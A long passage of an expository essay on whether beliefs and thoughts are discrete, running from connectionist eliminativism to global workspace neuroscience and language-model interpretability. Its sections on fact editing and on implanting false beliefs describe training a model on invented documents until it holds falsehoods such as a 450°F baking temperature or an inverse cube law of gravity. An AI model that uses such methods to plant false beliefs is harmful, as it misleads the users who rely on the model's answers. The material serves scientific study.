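The comparison proves less than it seems to. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks can end up with very different weights even if they learn exactly the same propositions. We can also add the extra belief to the first network without retraining it. The ninth and tenth input units are off for all sixteen original propositions, because only the code for eggs uses them. We can set their weights so that together they affect each hidden unit exactly as the fourteenth input unit does. "Fish have eggs" will then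 produce the same output as "Fish have fins", so the network will accept it. It will reject "Dogs have eggs", as it rejects "Dogs have fins", and its sixteen original answers will not change.

This works only because eggs were new to the network. To make it stop accepting "Cats have legs" but keep accepting everything else it accepts, we would have to change weights that it also uses for other propositions.

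### Which belief did the work?

Some critics replied that each proposition does have its own state, the pattern it produces in the hidden units. "Dogs have fur", for example, produces the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues answered that such a pattern exists only while the proposition is at the input. The patterns might be occurrent thoughts, but they can't be standing beliefs.

The critics could instead identify the standing belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern when someone enters the proposition. Dispositions last even when nothing triggers them, as a sugar cube remains soluble while it is dry. But Ramsey and colleagues object that all the network's dispositions depend on the same weights, so it is hard to see how one could be active while another is inactive, as can happen with Clouseau's two beliefs.

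Egan thinks this asks too much of a theory of belief. Standing beliefs might depend on the weights and occurrent beliefs on the current activity, with no single kind of state underlying both. She also objects that a belief could lack a separate physical part and still have effects, because a widely spread state can be a cause. The gene for sickle cell anaemia, for example, has a distinct effect on the body, although the chemical structure that makes it up may not be a distinct unit in biochemical terms.

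Egan reports that Forster and Saidel designed a simple distributed network that can gain or lose a single representation. Their paper, *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, presents a network as a counterexample to the idea that when one stored representation is active, everything else stored in the same units and connections must be active too. Such a counterexample works only if the representations that can be active separately do share units.

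The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to identify the belief that caused an action without finding it inside the network. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich describes the proposal using the example of someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. This person would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but would still have called without the belief that cats have fur. On Clark's proposal, the belief about the crash was therefore a cause of the call and the belief about cats was not.

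Stich objects that this test fails when a person has two reasons that are each sufficient. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that his belief about the train played no part. This is a good objection to Clark's test, but researchers can also test an artificial network by changing its activity partway through processing and seeing what happens to the answer. They have used this method to look for facts in language models.

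Ramsey and colleagues admit that their argument could be refuted on this point. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, but someone who knows how the storage works can still delete that sentence alone. If researchers found a hidden system like this in a distributed network, they write, their argument "would be seriously undermined". They thought it was up to their critics to find one.

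### Do people have a theory of the brain?

The first premise has attracted just as much criticism. Egan agrees that people think of beliefs as internal causes of behaviour, but she denies that they have any view about what those causes are made of. By the age of six or seven, children can explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, but there is no evidence that they have opinions about how the brain stores beliefs. We can predict whether Ruth will put on her coat without knowing whether her belief is a small part of her brain, a state of the whole brain or something in an immaterial soul. On this view, the story about Henry shows only that a person can stop holding one belief, not whether he also loses one piece of his brain's storage.

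Only a much stranger discovery would show that people have no beliefs. Egan imagines a robot that behaves like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs by remote control. If most humans were like this, beliefs would not cause their behaviour, and the everyday theory would be false.

In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan argues against the eliminativists that neural networks threaten common sense only if it requires beliefs to be separate, sentence-like states, and that nobody has shown it does. If common sense requires only that something in the brain makes talk of beliefs true, neural networks are no threat to it. He adds that introspection does not help the eliminativists. His own spontaneous thinking seems to him to consist mostly of loose associations, and it becomes orderly when he puts it into words.

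Ramsey and colleagues also argue that any number of networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and that these networks may have nothing in common that anyone could describe in terms of units and weights. They conclude that those who believe that dogs have fur do not form a natural group. Clark argued in *Beyond Eliminativism* (1989) that a good explanation can group together things that are physically very different. He would reply that the group is real and useful at a higher level of description, because its members have similar expectations about dogs.

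Later, Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, doubted that a single network in the brain has a region devoted to a familiar idea such as a mouse eating seeds. He expected many networks to share the job, each doing a small part that we have no everyday name for. His reason was that brain damage can take away surprisingly specific abilities. On this account, when we say that someone believes something, we are describing what the whole person is ready to do.

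Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, was unconvinced by Clark's account of common sense. Clark also held that a creature has concepts only if it can judge that it has misapplied one. Stich doubted that his cat could do this, but several members of his family would have insisted that the cat had beliefs. He complained more generally that philosophers, himself included, repeatedly made claims about what ordinary people think without doing experiments to find out.

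That complaint weakens the first premise at least as much as it weakens the replies to it. The stories about Henry and Clouseau are good evidence that people think beliefs can come and go separately and have separate effects, but poor evidence that people think the brain stores beliefs separately.

### From a false theory to no beliefs

Even if the first two premises are true, people might still have beliefs and be badly wrong about what beliefs are. Astronomers before Copernicus were very wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that the planets they talked about did not exist. Chemists, however, did conclude that caloric, the fluid that was supposed to make things hot, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues think that if their networks were right, beliefs would turn out not to exist either, but they offer no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart and say the verdict is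 a judgment call.

Stich later gave up on this step. In *Do True Believers Exist?* he points out that getting from "people say many false things about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs" requires a theory of what words refer to. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything people say about them, small mistakes about almost anything would imply that it doesn't exist. If a word can refer to something that people have described quite wrongly, as the philosopher William Lycan held, it is hard to see why "phlogiston", the name of an imaginary substance that chemists once used to explain burning, doesn't refer to oxygen. The 1990 paper had recommended a theory between these two. Stich now thought that no theory is correct for cases like this, and that eliminativism is therefore probably neither true nor false.

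### Sentences in the head

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had already argued in 1988 that the mind does not work like these networks. Fodor's language of thought hypothesis holds that people think in an inner code with words and grammar. To believe that the pharmacy closes at six is to have an inner sentence with that meaning, stored or used in the way characteristic of beliefs. If this is right, propositional modularity is easy to explain, because sentences are separate items.

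In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn base their case partly on what they call the systematicity of thought. Anyone who can think that Ruth trusts Omar can also think that Omar trusts Ruth. A mind that builds thoughts out of symbols would have this ability automatically, since both thoughts use the same symbols in a different order. A network with an unrelated pattern for each thought could easily have one thought without the other. *Classical and Connectionist Models* (Corbi, 1993) lists two related features that Fodor thinks only inner sentences can explain: people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, and a word makes the same contribution to the meaning of each sentence it appears in.

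Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that the brain could be a neural network with symbols running on top of it, as they do on a computer's transistors. Ramsey and colleagues excluded this case by limiting their argument to networks that are supposed to explain thinking itself, with no layer of symbols above them.

Corbi points out that the case for inner sentences is an inference to the best explanation, so it holds only until someone finds a better explanation. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, suggested several alternatives. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) reply that researchers had already tried many times to represent structure in neural networks, so the two are compatible. Frankland and Greene's two patches of temporal cortex, one for who acts and one for who is acted on, suggest how a brain could represent structure.

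In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) held that the numbers in a network stand for features much finer than the concepts people are aware of using. Egan explains that Smolensky's patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar resemble one another but share no exact part. Such a network could treat these thoughts similarly without containing a symbol for coffee. The philosopher Martin Davies thought this was another route to eliminativism, because he held that having a concept requires one mechanism that works whenever a person uses it. Egan again answers that common sense includes no view about the mechanism.

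Clark suggested that people's thinking becomes systematic partly because they learn a public language, which is itself systematic. Stich's 1994 review quotes him admitting that this is only a possibility. According to the review, Clark also argued that Fodor himself believes anything a person knows may affect whether they accept a new claim, and admits that symbol systems are bad at taking so much into account at once. Networks are good at weighing many considerations together, so each side could explain something that the other could not.

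Even the language of thought hypothesis does not posit a stored sentence for every belief. Ruth believes that the pharmacy is smaller than France, though she has never considered it. Egan notes that no mind has room to store a sentence for each belief like this. Defenders of the theory therefore treat most standing beliefs as dispositions and posit sentences only for the thoughts that take part in actual thinking.

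Language models have since shown that a neural network can behave systematically. They are networks trained to predict text, and they easily handle both "Ruth trusts Omar" and "Omar trusts Ruth", though they may do so by learning something like symbols. They also store far more than sixteen propositions, so researchers can test whether just one can be changed.

### Editing a single fact

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each with its own weights. In 2022, Meng and colleagues looked for the layers that matter most when a model completes a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, causal tracing. Researchers remove the activations at one layer, or replace them with those from a different input, and measure how much the model's answer changes. The largest effects often came from a few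 middle layers.

Meng and colleagues treated these layers as a lookup table. The words "Eiffel Tower" produce a pattern that works as a key, and the layer outputs a second pattern that steers the model towards "Paris". Their editing method changed the weights so that the same key would lead to a different answer, such as "Rome". If it had worked perfectly, it would have been much like deleting one node from a semantic network and adding another.

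A year later, Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was no guide to where an edit would work best. They could change a fact by editing layers other than those where tracing had located it. So a successful edit does not show where the model stores the fact, since the edit could also work by intervening between that place and the model's output.

Edits also tend to change too little. A person who learns that the pharmacy has moved will stop giving directions to the old address. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a test called RippleEdits, which uses about 5,000 edits to check whether a model also updates the facts that depend on the edited one. Methods that changed the weights scored below 50%. Stating the new fact in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, worked better.

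Edits can also change things they should leave alone. To predict which other facts an edit would disturb, Baser and colleagues recorded the model's activation for each fact at the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies. They then compared pairs of facts by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two activations divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

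They tested 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, using five editing methods. The more two facts overlapped, the more an edit to one changed the model's output for the other. The rank correlation between overlap and change was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in exactly the same order. Some affected facts were unrelated in meaning to the edited one, such as a fact about music that shifted after an edit about politics.

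We would expect this from Ramsey and colleagues' picture, in which every weight helps to store many propositions. But the result doesn't show how often edits do serious damage. Baser and colleagues chose their pairs to include a wide range of effects, and measured shifts in the model's output that may be too small to change its answer. The largest of the three models had only eight billion weights.

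### Cakes at 450 degrees

Changing a model's answer to one question may not change what we would call a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply three methods could implant 24 false facts in a model with 70 billion weights. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers either stated the fact in a persuasive prompt, edited the weights directly, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true.

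They then set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial kitchen or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Both prompting and training on documents made the model use the false temperature in these tasks. Direct editing did poorly, often implanting one aspect of the fact without the rest. However, the test was demanding for this method, because Slocum and colleagues had to break a detailed story into single-sentence edits.

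Prompted models often gave up the false fact when challenged. Models trained on documents usually kept it, even when the researchers told them that their training included something false, or when a second model argued with them for four turns. Training failed more often when the false fact contradicted basic science. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

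It is hard to say whether that last model believes the inverse cube law. Clark holds that believing something means being ready for a wide range of actions and responses, and this model is ready for only some of them. If beliefs were separate items, each either stored or not, the question should have a definite answer.

The successful cases are awkward for eliminativists, though. The researchers could predict how a model would design an oven or plan a budget from the content of the belief they had tried to give it, without finding a separate part of the network that stored the belief. People ordinarily use beliefs to explain behaviour in this way.

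Slocum and colleagues could not have implanted one belief and nothing else. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, either the year has a different length or something else keeps it the same, so the researchers had to decide what else was true in their invented world. Daniel Dennett's thought experiment about writing a single belief into someone's brain raises a similar difficulty. The trained model also tended to bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions unless the researchers took special precautions, including mixing an equal number of ordinary web pages into the training data.

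*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to avoid training a model separately for each fact. The researchers trained it once on documents about many invented facts, with the relevant fact in a marked space at the start of each document. They wanted the model to treat any new fact placed there like something it had learned in its original training. The method came close to separate training on some tests but fell short on others, and it worked better as the number of training facts increased.

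A fact in a prompt is about as close as a language model comes to having one of Fodor's inner sentences. It is a separate item, and a user can delete it without changing the model's weights. But how the model uses the fact depends on what it has learned about ovens, cakes and gravity, which is stored in the weights.

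## Does thinking come in separate episodes?

When Ruth remembers at 5:40 that the pharmacy closes at six, the thought seems to start as she looks at her watch and to be over by the time she is looking for her coat. The brain activity behind it probably involves many regions, but it could still have a definite beginning and end.

### A stream with joints

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James wrote that consciousness "does not appear to itself chopped up in bits". Even when a clap of thunder suddenly breaks a silence, he thought, we hear it as thunder breaking a silence, so some awareness of the silence carries over into the new experience. He wrote that the passage from one thought to the next is no more a break than a joint in a bamboo is a break in the wood.

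James's disagreement with Peter Geach, who held that thoughts can be counted, is smaller than it looks. James compared thinking to bamboo, which is continuous but has joints we can count. He also compared it to the life of a bird, which perches for a while and then flies quickly to another perch.

He was more insistent that a thought has no smaller thoughts inside it. Suppose someone says "the pack of cards is on the table". According to James, the whole thought is there before the first word, as an intention to say it, and again after the last. In between, the cards are most prominent at one moment and the table at another, but the thought at each moment is still about the cards being on the table. If he is right, someone who interrupted Ruth's thought halfway would not find half a proposition.

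James relied mostly on introspection, though he admitted that stopping a thought to look at it changes it. He also argued that activity in one part of the brain never dies away instantly, so brain states must shade into one another, and therefore experiences must too. But, as Elijah Chudnoff pointed out, thoughts could be separate even if the brain processes behind them are continuous.

### No finish line in the brain

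In 1992, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued against the idea that every experience has an exact starting time. They thought it depended on what they called the Cartesian Theater, a single place in the brain where everything a person perceives arrives and becomes conscious. Descartes had proposed that this place was the pineal gland. Almost nobody believes that now, but people still ask when a perception "enters consciousness", as if there were a definite point at which it became conscious.

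Different parts of the brain detect an object's shape, colour and movement at different times. If signal A reaches one region before signal B, and B reaches another region before A, neither counts as the order in which the person experienced them. In Dennett and Kinsbourne's multiple drafts model, the brain holds several versions of events at once and continually revises them. The person's report depends partly on when someone asks for it, and no version is the true record of what the person experienced.

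They illustrated this with an experiment by Kolers and von Grünau. A red spot flashes on a screen, and a fifth of a second later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report seeing a single spot that moves across and turns green about halfway. But the brain has no information about the green spot until it flashes, and by then the moving spot should already have changed colour.

There are two obvious explanations. The brain might delay the whole experience until it has filled in the movement. Or the person might first experience two stationary spots, and a false memory of movement might replace that experience within a fraction of a second. Asking people to press a button as soon as they see red does not show which explanation is right. They would press before the brain could process the green spot, but a supporter of the first explanation can say that they reacted to the red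 spot before becoming conscious of it. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that no measurement or report could ever favour one explanation over the other, and that the difference between them is only verbal.

A critic could reply that there may be a fact here that nobody can discover. Dennett and Kinsbourne answer that without a finish line, nothing could make such a fact true. Their argument is persuasive, but it covers only a few hundred milliseconds. It doesn't settle whether Ruth was thinking about the pharmacy at twenty to six and about football ten minutes earlier. It would also be weaker if researchers found an event in the brain, rather than a place, that marked the start of awareness.

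### The global workspace

Global workspace theory proposes such an event. In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars suggested that the brain contains many specialised processes, such as those that recognise faces, work out the grammar of sentences or keep the body upright. They mostly run side by side without awareness. A workspace with limited capacity selects one item at a time and makes it available to all of these processes, which the theory calls broadcasting. The person can then talk about the item, remember it and reason with it. According to the theory, being conscious of something is the same thing as having it in this workspace.

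The limited capacity would explain why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla costume, and why someone doing two tasks at once may become aware of the second stimulus several hundred milliseconds late.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the neural version of the theory, which they helped to develop, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a discussion of evidence that a language model has something similar. On their account, the brain's workspace is a network of neurons with long fibres, found in many areas but most densely towards the front of the brain and in parts of the parietal and temporal lobes. A weak stimulus produces a brief wave of activity in specialised areas, which soon fades. If the stimulus is strong enough, the activity suddenly begins to amplify itself after about 250 milliseconds and spreads through the network, which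 they call ignition.

Ignition would be a discrete event spread widely across the brain. It need not bring back the Cartesian Theater, because no single region has to receive the signal. Dehaene and Naccache compare broadcasting to Dennett's later idea that conscious contents have "fame in the brain", meaning that they influence many other processes. A content could become conscious quickly without there being an exact instant when it did, just as a person can become famous overnight.

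### Faint vowels

Researchers can test for ignition by presenting a stimulus so faint that people notice it only some of the time, and comparing the brain's responses. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues played vowels hidden in noise to 20 people and recorded the electrical activity at their scalps (*Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, 2021). After each trial, the listeners said which vowel it was and rated how audible it was.

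Average activity cannot show whether ignition occurs. Suppose silence produces a response of 0, a loud vowel 10, and a faint vowel 5 on average. The faint vowel might produce about 5 every time, or 0 on half the trials and 10 on the other half. The standard deviation, which measures how much the trials vary, is close to 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. If ignition is all-or-none, responses should therefore vary most when the vowel is at the edge of hearing.

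For roughly the first 250 milliseconds, the strength of the response changed gradually with the strength of the vowel. From then until about 700 milliseconds, the responses to vowels near the threshold split into a high group and a low group. When people said they had heard nothing, this later activity stayed close to the level for silence, however strong the vowel had been. Sergent and colleagues could use the group a response fell into to predict fairly well whether someone would report hearing a vowel.

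But the listeners had to make a choice, which might have caused the split. So the researchers played the same sounds while people did unrelated tasks, such as mental arithmetic, and occasionally asked what was on their minds. The sound was on their minds 19% of the time. The split was still there, and activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after a sound predicted, better than chance, whether people would mention it.

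A large, late electrical wave did disappear without the task. It resembled the P300, which researchers had often taken as a sign of conscious awareness. The wave seems to have depended on having to respond to the sound, as did activity in areas that prepare movements. Activity in the temporal lobe and the lower prefrontal cortex continued without the task. The experiment is good evidence that the brain's response to a faint sound takes one of two forms, though this split might be an effect of becoming aware rather than awareness itself.

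### When does seeing a picture stop?

Ignition should also mark changes in what people are conscious of even when the stimuli aren't faint. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested this in 256 people. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on what each predicted and what would count as failure, and researchers committed to neither collected and analysed the data.

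The rival theory, integrated information theory, holds that consciousness depends on how much the parts of a network influence one another as a single whole. Its supporters expect this to happen mainly towards the back of the cortex and to last as long as the experience. Workspace theorists predicted one burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, with the brain storing the content in between without sustained activity. On their account, a continuous experience can depend on two brief events.

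Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Some were scanned with fMRI, and others with sensors that detected the magnetic fields of brain activity. Another 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains.

The prefrontal cortex responded with a burst of activity when a picture appeared, but the predicted second burst was missing. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts at the expected times. The method could detect this pattern, since it found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas. A less restricted search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but they came too early. Prefrontal activity also reflected only part of what people saw. It differed between faces and objects but not between one face and another, and there was little sign that it varied with which way a face was turned.

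Integrated information theory did no better. It predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but they did not. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes there stayed active for that long. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen longer.

These results weaken the workspace theory's account of how experiences end more than its account of how they begin. They do not count against the split that Sergent and colleagues found, because every picture was easy to see. Dehaene, who took part in the test as a supporter of the theory, still describes ignition as well established in his commentary with Naccache, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the theory's supporters have published their own interpretation of the 2025 data. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace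 and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

### Six thousand thoughts a day

An experimenter can choose when to present a vowel or a picture, but most thoughts don't begin at a chosen time. In *Brain meta-state transitions demarcate thoughts across task contexts*, Tseng and Poppenk (2020) looked for the boundaries between thoughts in fMRI scans of 184 people, who watched film clips in some sessions and rested in others.

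The scanner took an image every second. Tseng and Poppenk reduced each image to the activity of 15 known brain networks, then used an algorithm to place all the images from a session on a flat map, with similar ones close together. While the brain stayed in roughly the same state, successive images formed a short trail. When the state changed, the next image landed some distance away. They counted each prominent jump as a transition and found a median of about 6.5 per minute, or about one every nine seconds. At that rate, there would be more than 6,000 in a 16-hour waking day.

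The films provided the best evidence that these transitions are related to thinking. Two people watched the clips and marked where each new event in the story began. Transitions lined up with these events more closely than with camera cuts or changes in sound, and tended to occur at similar times in different viewers. When the researchers scrambled the timing of the brain data, the transitions no longer lined up with the films.

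However, the raters marked an average of 7.5 events and 37.3 smaller actions per clip, or roughly two events and ten actions a minute. Since the median transition rate lies between these two rates, many transitions probably came when no new event was beginning. The transition rate also depends on the method. Tseng and Poppenk averaged the network activity over five seconds, which would blur together shorter thoughts, and they had to choose how large a jump should count as a transition.

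The evidence is weaker for people at rest, because nobody asked them what they were thinking. Tseng and Poppenk point out that similar brain areas were active at transitions during films and at rest, and that people with more transitions during films also had more at rest. People who scored higher for neuroticism, which some psychologists associate with a noisier mind, had slightly more transitions, but the correlation was 0.15, so neuroticism accounted for about 2% of the differences between people. Stable differences between people's brains could produce these results even if the transitions at rest did not coincide with new thoughts.

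Kérébel and Sackur (2026), in *Dynamics of the stream of thought*, asked 61 people to let their minds wander and press a key whenever they noticed that the topic had changed. The average stretch on one topic lasted 20.3 seconds, which would make about 2,800 stretches a day. Earlier estimates ranged from 5 to 40 seconds, and the shortest came from an experiment in which people reported any change in their experience, not just a new topic.

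The timing of the key presses gave a clue to what causes a change. If a new thought were equally likely to start at any moment, very short stretches would be the most common. If thoughts changed at regular intervals, nearly all stretches would be about the same length. For 46 of 60 people, the best fit was a model in which something builds up until it reaches a threshold. Kérébel and Sackur suggest that this something might be an urge to think about something new.

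Their data might instead reflect thought that drifts continuously, with people pressing the key once it has drifted far enough. Kérébel and Sackur think this is less likely, partly because when people said words aloud as they came to mind, the words tended to jump further apart in meaning just before a key press. But asking people to divide up their thoughts may also encourage them to think in a more divided way.

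One topic can include several thoughts in Geach's sense. In 20 seconds, Ruth might think that the pharmacy closes at six, that it is already 5:40, that she needs her coat and that it might rain. That is at least four thoughts if we count propositions, but only one if we count topics.

### Thoughts without words

Propositions would be easier to count if people always thought in sentences, but many say they don't. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave people a beeper that went off at random during their day. At each beep, they noted what they had been experiencing just before it, and an interviewer questioned them in detail within about a day. Some reported thinking something specific without words or images. One woman was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck, but she was not saying this to herself or picturing either vehicle. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized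 thinking. In 2008, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt reported finding it in about 22% of the moments they sampled from 30 students, almost as often as inner speech.

James complained that psychologists ignored mental states that had no name. His example was the intention to say a sentence, which is a thought that comes before its words.

We have good reasons to doubt these reports, though. The woman may have had words in mind and forgotten them before she picked up her notebook. Her interviewer may have unintentionally taught her to sort her experiences into Hurlburt's categories. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has suggested that people in her position infer their thoughts from what they were doing, so quickly that it feels like observation. And if Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, a beep half a second later might have produced a different report, and there would be no fact about which report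 was correct.

Simple forgetting is less of a worry with Hurlburt's method, because the beeps are unpredictable, people describe only the last moment before each one, and interviewers try to avoid leading questions. The method does not rule out Carruthers's explanation, though, because a quick enough inference would feel the same to the person making it. Each beep also samples only a single moment, so it cannot show when a thought began or how long it lasted.

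### Sudden and widespread

The case that a discrete event can involve widespread brain activity is strongest for perceptions such as hearing a faint vowel, when a network that includes temporal and frontal areas settles into one of two states within about a third of a second. Ruth's thought may start in the same way, since looking at her watch gives her brain a stimulus to respond to. But she remembers the closing time rather than seeing it, and we would be extrapolating if we assumed that recalling a memory produces the same abrupt change across a network.

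It is even harder to say when her thought ends. The prefrontal cortex gave no clear signal when a picture vanished from the screen, and a thought about a pharmacy has no such outside event to mark its end. It may give way to the thought of her coat. A mind reader with a perfect recording of her brain at twenty to six might be able to find when the thought began to within a few tenths of a second, but would still have to decide how much of the recording belonged to it.

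## Do language models contain discrete thoughts?

Neuroscientists trying to divide Ruth's thinking into separate thoughts have only partial, indirect recordings. Researchers can record every number in a language model, change any of them and run the same text again. So it should be easier to find out whether a model has separate states for separate thoughts, if they know which patterns to look for.

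Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers called an activation. At the first layer, the activation encodes little more than which token it belongs to. Each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result to it. Layers also use a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a table of weights called the unembedding matrix to score how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.

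Suppose the text is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The activation at "is" starts out representing little more than the word "is" and ends up representing a prediction of "8". If the model has a thought about spiders, that thought must occur somewhere in between.

### Splitting an activation into parts

Researchers once hoped that each unit in a language model would stand for one concept, but many units respond to several unrelated things. We would expect this from superposition, as in the network that used two units for red, green and blue. We knew the arrow for each colour in that network in advance, but researchers have to discover the arrows in a language model.

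One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few parts at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it with two equations:

f = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + b

Here x is the model's activation, and f lists the strength of each unit in the autoencoder. The autoencoder learns the numbers in E, D, a and b, and the function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of D is an arrow that belongs to one unit. The autoencoder produces its reconstruction, x̂, by multiplying each arrow by its unit's strength and adding up the results.

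Training minimizes |x − x̂|² + λS(f). The first term measures the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. S(f) grows as more units become active, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers then label each unit based on the passages that activate it, using labels such as "famous people".

Leask and colleagues applied autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 units to GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. On average, only about 35 to 44 units were active at once. This seems useful for mind reading because it turns an unreadable list of numbers into a short list of labelled concepts.

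### Which atoms are the right ones?

If the units were the model's own basic concepts, autoencoders of different sizes should mostly learn the same ones. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be broken into smaller ones. They found that autoencoders do not produce such a set.

They first moved units from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these units improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 units had a unit for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the 768-unit version. Other units repeated information the smaller autoencoder already had, and made its reconstructions worse unless the researchers removed the units that overlapped with them.

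The researchers then took an autoencoder with 49,152 units and trained another autoencoder on its arrows, to see whether the arrows had parts. The arrow for Albert Einstein broke down into arrows for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The average arrow had about four parts. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right unit from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

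The penalty for active units helps to explain this. An autoencoder can represent a blue square with two units, "blue" and "square", or, if it is large enough, with one unit for the combination, like the codes for coloured shapes described earlier. Training favours the single unit because fewer units are then active, so the autoencoder can end up with a dedicated unit for blue squares even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

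The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the arrows. Leask and colleagues also studied just two small models, and they leave open whether another method could find canonical units. A later paper, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, reports that autoencoder units can respond to more than one concept and can duplicate one another. So we can't count the concepts in an activation by counting active autoencoder units, just as we can't count thoughts by counting jumps in an fMRI recording, since both totals depend on the researcher's settings.

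### Finding the words a model could produce

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in an activation that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they did the research.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, uses derivatives. If raising one number in an activation by 0.01 raises a number in the last layer by 0.02, the derivative is 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that covers every pairing of an earlier number with a later one. For each layer, the researchers computed an average Jacobian:

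J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ℓ | The layer the researchers want to read |
| t | The position of a token in the text |
| t′ | The same position or any later one |
| h(ℓ, t) | The activation at layer ℓ and position t |
| h(final, t′) | The activation at the last layer and position t′ |
| ∂ … / ∂ … | The table of derivatives, showing how the last layer responds to tiny changes at layer ℓ |
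| E | The average over positions and over 1,000 passages of text |

The average separates what an activation represents from how the model uses it in a particular passage. In the question about webs, a pattern that represents a spider makes "8" more likely. In a story about a frightened child, the same pattern might make "scream" more likely. Over many passages, these effects largely cancel out, leaving a tendency to produce the word "spider".

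To read an activation h, the researchers compute softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h)). Here W is the model's unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before W, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which rank the tokens. Each token has a lens vector, which is its row of the matrix W · J(ℓ), and the token scores highly when the activation has a large component along that vector.

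We could usually build any activation by combining enough lens vectors, because there are more lens vectors than numbers in an activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that we can make by adding together at most k lens vectors, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. They usually set k to 25 or less.

If the three colour arrows were lens vectors and k were 1, the J-space would be three straight lines running out from the centre of the sheet, and the rest of the sheet would lie outside it. The researchers split any activation into the nearest point in the J-space and the remainder.

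### Swapping a spider for an ant

When Sonnet 4.5 processed the question about webs, "spider" appeared in the lens readings from its middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

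They repeated this with 50 questions with an unstated middle step, each time choosing a random replacement of the same kind. In 70% of cases, the model gave the answer that matched the replacement.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model represents the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" vector overlaps with the vector for "8", so that exchanging spider for ant partly exchanges 8 for 6, both swaps should take effect at the same layers.

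Swaps also changed what the model planned to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with "the coming fight". The word "fight" was already in the lens readings at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

Another experiment tested whether different processes use the same representation. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space while the model completed several sentences about France. The same edit changed the model's answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the model also gave the yuan as the currency.

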